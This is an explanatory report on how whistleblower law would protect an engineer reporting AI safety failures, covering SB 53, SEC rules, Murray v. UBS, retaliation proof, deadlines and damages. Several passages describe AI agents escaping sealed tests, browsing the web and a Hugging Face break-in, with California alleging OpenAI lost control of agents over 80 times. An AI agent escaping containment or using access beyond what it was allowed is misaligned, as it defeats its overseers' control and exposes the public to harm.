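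### Can either office judge a technical claim?

The two offices would ask different questions about the same logs:

| | California's attorney general | SEC |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did the company break California law? | Did the company mislead investors or break another securities law? |
| Can it demand documents? | Yes, by subpoena | Yes, by subpoena |
| Can it make the company change its testing? | Through a court order or a settlement | Only indirectly, as part of a securities case |
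| Does it pay whistleblowers? | SB 53 provides no award | Yes, in successful cases above the threshold |

Either office would need someone who can tell whether an agent escaped or used a route that a colleague had left open on purpose. Ganz and Koch wrote in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* (2025) that California's government barely had such expertise, although the attorney general's office had announced that it was hiring an AI expert. They cite an AIWI survey of frontier lab employees in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Ganz and Koch don't give the number of respondents, and Koch founded AIWI, so the result deserves some caution. The worry is still reasonable, because one expert could read the engineer's logs in an afternoon but couldn't reconstruct months of agent tests at a company with thousands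 of staff.

The SEC has added technical staff to catch fraud. In its results for fiscal 2026, the SEC (2026) reported hiring technologists and data specialists and opening an Office of Super Intelligence and Analytics, which uses AI to look for patterns of misconduct. The agency says it is still concentrating on companies' disclosures about AI, according to Bracewell's *Fewer Cases, Sharper Focus* (2026). That would help with an engineer's claim that a company's annual report describes sealed tests while its agents are browsing the web, but the SEC would be poorly suited to judge whether the agents are dangerous.

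An insider can make up for some of this. In one case from the SEC's 2025 report, a whistleblower explained complicated transactions to the staff, identified key witnesses and documents, and helped them write subpoenas and narrower requests. The SEC said this saved its staff significant time. The whistleblower still received no money because the SEC hadn't collected any when it issued its final order.

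### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how hard the work is without that kind of help. On 4 August 2026, MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reported that 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, had told OpenAI to keep everything related to the break-in. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) invited anyone with information about this or similar incidents to get in touch. OpenAI said at the time that it looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

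California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. In the complaint, he alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. By the state's account, OpenAI did admit losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that the figure doesn't mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

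OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). These statements don't directly address the charge about the subpoenas. OpenAI may have an answer, since companies often negotiate over broad subpoenas before handing over much, and it has a fair reason to protect details that could help an attacker. No court has ruled on any of this.

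The complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped, which shows a gap in the state's evidence. Missing the signs would have been careless, but ignoring them would mean that OpenAI knew about the danger and went ahead. The state needs to know what, if anything, the team that saw the message board in May told others, and OpenAI hasn't said. A member of that team could probably answer quickly.

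No public source says that a whistleblower prompted California's lawsuit against OpenAI. NPR reports that the state drew on published material, including OpenAI's own disclosures. The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up, and Bonta's office was still asking people with relevant information to get in touch when he announced the lawsuit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

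The engineer's letter would also help an investigator request specific records. A company that receives a subpoena for "all documents about loss of control" can decide which documents fit the description. It has very little discretion if the investigator demands one numbered report, its ticket history and a log file with a particular hash. If the company can't produce the file, it has to explain why.

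The lawsuit also shows how California can try to make a company act. Bonta wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. Courts can count violations in other ways, so the total could be far higher. An order to change how the company tests its models would matter more, but the state has to win or settle first.

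### How an employee proves retaliation

The company might retaliate by firing the engineer while the attorney general is still reading the letter. A company can also retaliate by cutting someone's pay or hours, harassing them or reassigning them to undesirable work, as CEB notes in *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026).

The engineer first has to connect the dismissal to a protected disclosure. If the managers never learned about the letter, they can't have fired the engineer because of it. They did know about the internal report, so the engineer may have a stronger claim based on that report than on the letter, even though the letter was the more serious step.

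SB 53 then divides the burden of proof in two, as FindLaw's text of section 1107.1 sets out:

1. The employee must show by a preponderance of the evidence that the protected disclosure was a contributing factor in the punishment. Preponderance means more likely than not. A contributing factor needn't be the main reason.
2. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. Clear and convincing means highly probable, which is much harder to show than more likely than not.

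Suppose a jury thinks it 90% likely that the report played some part in the dismissal, and 60% likely that the company would have fired the engineer anyway for missing deadlines. In most civil disputes, 60% would be enough for the company, but here the engineer wins because the company must show that its claim is highly probable. Courts don't put exact percentages on these standards. California's general whistleblower statute divides the burden of proof in the same way.

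Employees rarely have direct evidence, such as an email, that a manager meant to retaliate. In *Murray v. UBS* (2024), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that they don't have to prove such intent under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, only that their report contributed to the dismissal. Trevor Murray wrote research for UBS's clients on securities backed by commercial mortgages. He said that the bank's trading desk had pressed him to skew his reports in its favour, and that he told his supervisor. UBS dismissed him in February 2012, saying that it was cutting jobs. A jury found for Murray, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the judge hadn't told the jury that it must find retaliatory intent. The Supreme Court reversed the appeals court's decision.

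This fits the engineer's situation, because a manager who feels no hostility might still honestly think that someone who writes to compliance is "not a team player" and choose them for redundancy. Under *Murray*, that can be retaliation. The ruling interprets a federal law, so it doesn't bind courts applying SB 53, but SB 53 uses the same phrase, "contributing factor".

In February 2025, thirteen years after Murray's dismissal, the appeals court threw out his verdict again, leaving him without a final judgment in his favour. This time the reason was that the judge had let the jury find for him if his report merely "tended to affect" the decision to dismiss him, when the report must actually have contributed to it.

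### Why the earlier record matters

As in the October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI, the company and the employee may agree about the firing and dispute the reason. Suppose the engineer's company blames poor performance, and these records exist:

| Date | Record | What it helps to prove |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Annual review praising the engineer's work | The company was satisfied before the report |
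| 5 March | Security report; the ticket history shows that the manager opened it that afternoon | The manager knew about the disclosure |
| 26 March | The manager's first written criticism of the engineer's "judgment" | The complaints began after the report |
| 20 April | Dismissal | It came 46 days after the report |

Without the 5 March ticket, the manager could say that nobody mentioned the web traffic until late April. The engineer could produce a diary entry contradicting this, but if the entry dates from 21 April, the company will argue that the engineer wrote it with a lawsuit in mind. The ticket is more convincing because it dates from before the engineer had a dismissal to dispute.

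The same logic can help the company. An email from 20 February listing the engineer's job among those to be cut would be strong evidence of an independent reason, because it predates the report.

The engineer will lose access to the ticket on the day they are dismissed. A private note of the report's number and the relevant dates, without copies of company documents, is enough for a lawyer to request the originals during a lawsuit.

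### Deadlines, timing and temporary orders

The engineer can lose a good claim by waiting. The deadlines differ a lot:

| Claim | Usual deadline | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| California statutes, in court | Three years | Reinstatement, lost pay, other damages, legal fees |
| Complaint to California's Labor Commissioner | One year | Reinstatement, lost pay, a penalty of up to $10,000 |
| New York's section 740 | Two years | Reinstatement, lost pay, legal fees, sometimes punitive damages |
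| Sarbanes-Oxley | 180 days, to the US Department of Labor | Reinstatement, back pay with interest, other losses, legal fees |
| Dodd-Frank | Generally six years | Reinstatement, double back pay, legal fees |

SB 53's whistleblower section sets no deadline, so California's general three-year limit for claims under a statute applies. Sarbanes-Oxley allows 180 days, so someone dismissed on 20 April would have until 17 October to file. They could easily use up that time negotiating severance or waiting for the attorney general to reply.

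Since 2024, section 98.6 of California's Labor Code has also presumed retaliation if the employer acts within 90 days of certain protected activity, though the employer can rebut the presumption. The engineer's 46 days are within that limit. The presumption appears to cover disclosures under the general whistleblower statute but not those under SB 53, because lawmakers put SB 53's protections in a new chapter that section 98.6 doesn't mention. The engineer's lawyer would therefore want to bring claims under both laws. A company could also avoid the presumption by waiting until the 91st day, and the engineer would then have to prove the connection without it.

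Since a case can take years, a temporary court order may help the engineer more than a final judgment. Under SB 53, a covered employee can ask for one and must show reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred, which is easier than proving the whole case. The judge must also consider whether the dismissal would deter other covered employees from speaking up. The order stays in force while the company appeals. It doesn't stop the company from disciplining the employee for unrelated conduct, so the two sides might soon be back in court over whether the conduct is really unrelated.

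A judge could in principle order the company to keep paying the engineer, or to reinstate them, until the case ends. Nobody seems to have tested this under SB 53, which took effect only in January 2026.

### What a successful claim is worth

If the engineer earned $300,000 a year and needed 15 months to find a job with the same salary, the lost pay would be $375,000. Dodd-Frank would double that to $750,000 if the engineer had gone to the SEC before the company retaliated. Unvested shares could be worth several times as much. An employee can claim them as lost compensation, but the company will dispute what they would have been worth, especially if they aren't publicly traded.

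Reinstatement would restore the engineer's salary and might let their shares keep vesting, but the engineer would again work under managers they had reported to the state. Many people in that position would prefer money, and courts can sometimes award future lost pay instead of reinstatement.

Legal fees can determine whether an employee sues at all. SB 53 lets a court make the company pay the fees of an employee who wins. In Murray's first trial, the jury awarded him about $900,000 and the judge added almost $1.8 million for his lawyers, but the appeals court overturned both awards. Few employees could risk a legal bill that large. Many technology workers have also agreed to resolve disputes in private arbitration, which has no jury and often no public record. Congress exempted Sarbanes-Oxley claims from these agreements, but an employee may have to arbitrate a claim under state law.

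The $10,000 penalty adds little deterrence. LawAI calls it "meagre" and contrasts it with the $1 million maximum for other violations of SB 53. The $10,000 is less than two weeks of the engineer's salary, and a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for a large frontier developer, takes in that much in under 11 minutes. LawAI accepts that damages and court orders could deter a company even if the penalty doesn't. They probably could, but only if employees can afford to sue. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, proposed in Congress, would be a stronger deterrent because it would offer double back pay as well as compensation for other losses.

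### What the outcome figures measure

Employees who complain of retaliation under federal law seldom win a formal ruling. Richard Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), the best-known study of Sarbanes-Oxley complaints, covers more than 700 decisions from the law's first three years. Only 3.6% of employees won at the first stage, an investigation by the Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Of those who appealed to an administrative judge, 6.5% won. Congress has since widened the law, but OSHA still upholds only a small share of complaints. Considerably more end in a settlement.

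The low success rate does not show how many complaints were unfounded. Moberly found that many employees lost on legal requirements, such as whether the Act covered their employer, before anyone had decided why they were fired. Suppose 200 people who suffered retaliation file complaints. OSHA dismisses 100 of the complaints because they are late, fall outside the statute or lack proof. Another 60 people settle, 36 give up, and four win. The success rate is 2%, even though all 200 were telling the truth. The rate could also be 2% in a year when most of the complaints were baseless.

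The figures can't show how common retaliation is either, because they leave out the 800 people who never filed and everyone who raised a concern without being punished. A fall in complaints might mean that companies are behaving better or that employees have stopped expecting to win. Settlements are also hard to interpret. A company may pay because it retaliated or because a trial would cost more, and the terms are often confidential.

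The SEC's award figures don't measure retaliation. A person can receive an award for reporting fraud and still lose their job for reporting it. In one case from the SEC's 2025 report, several whistleblowers shared about $12 million, and some had suffered hardship because they reported.
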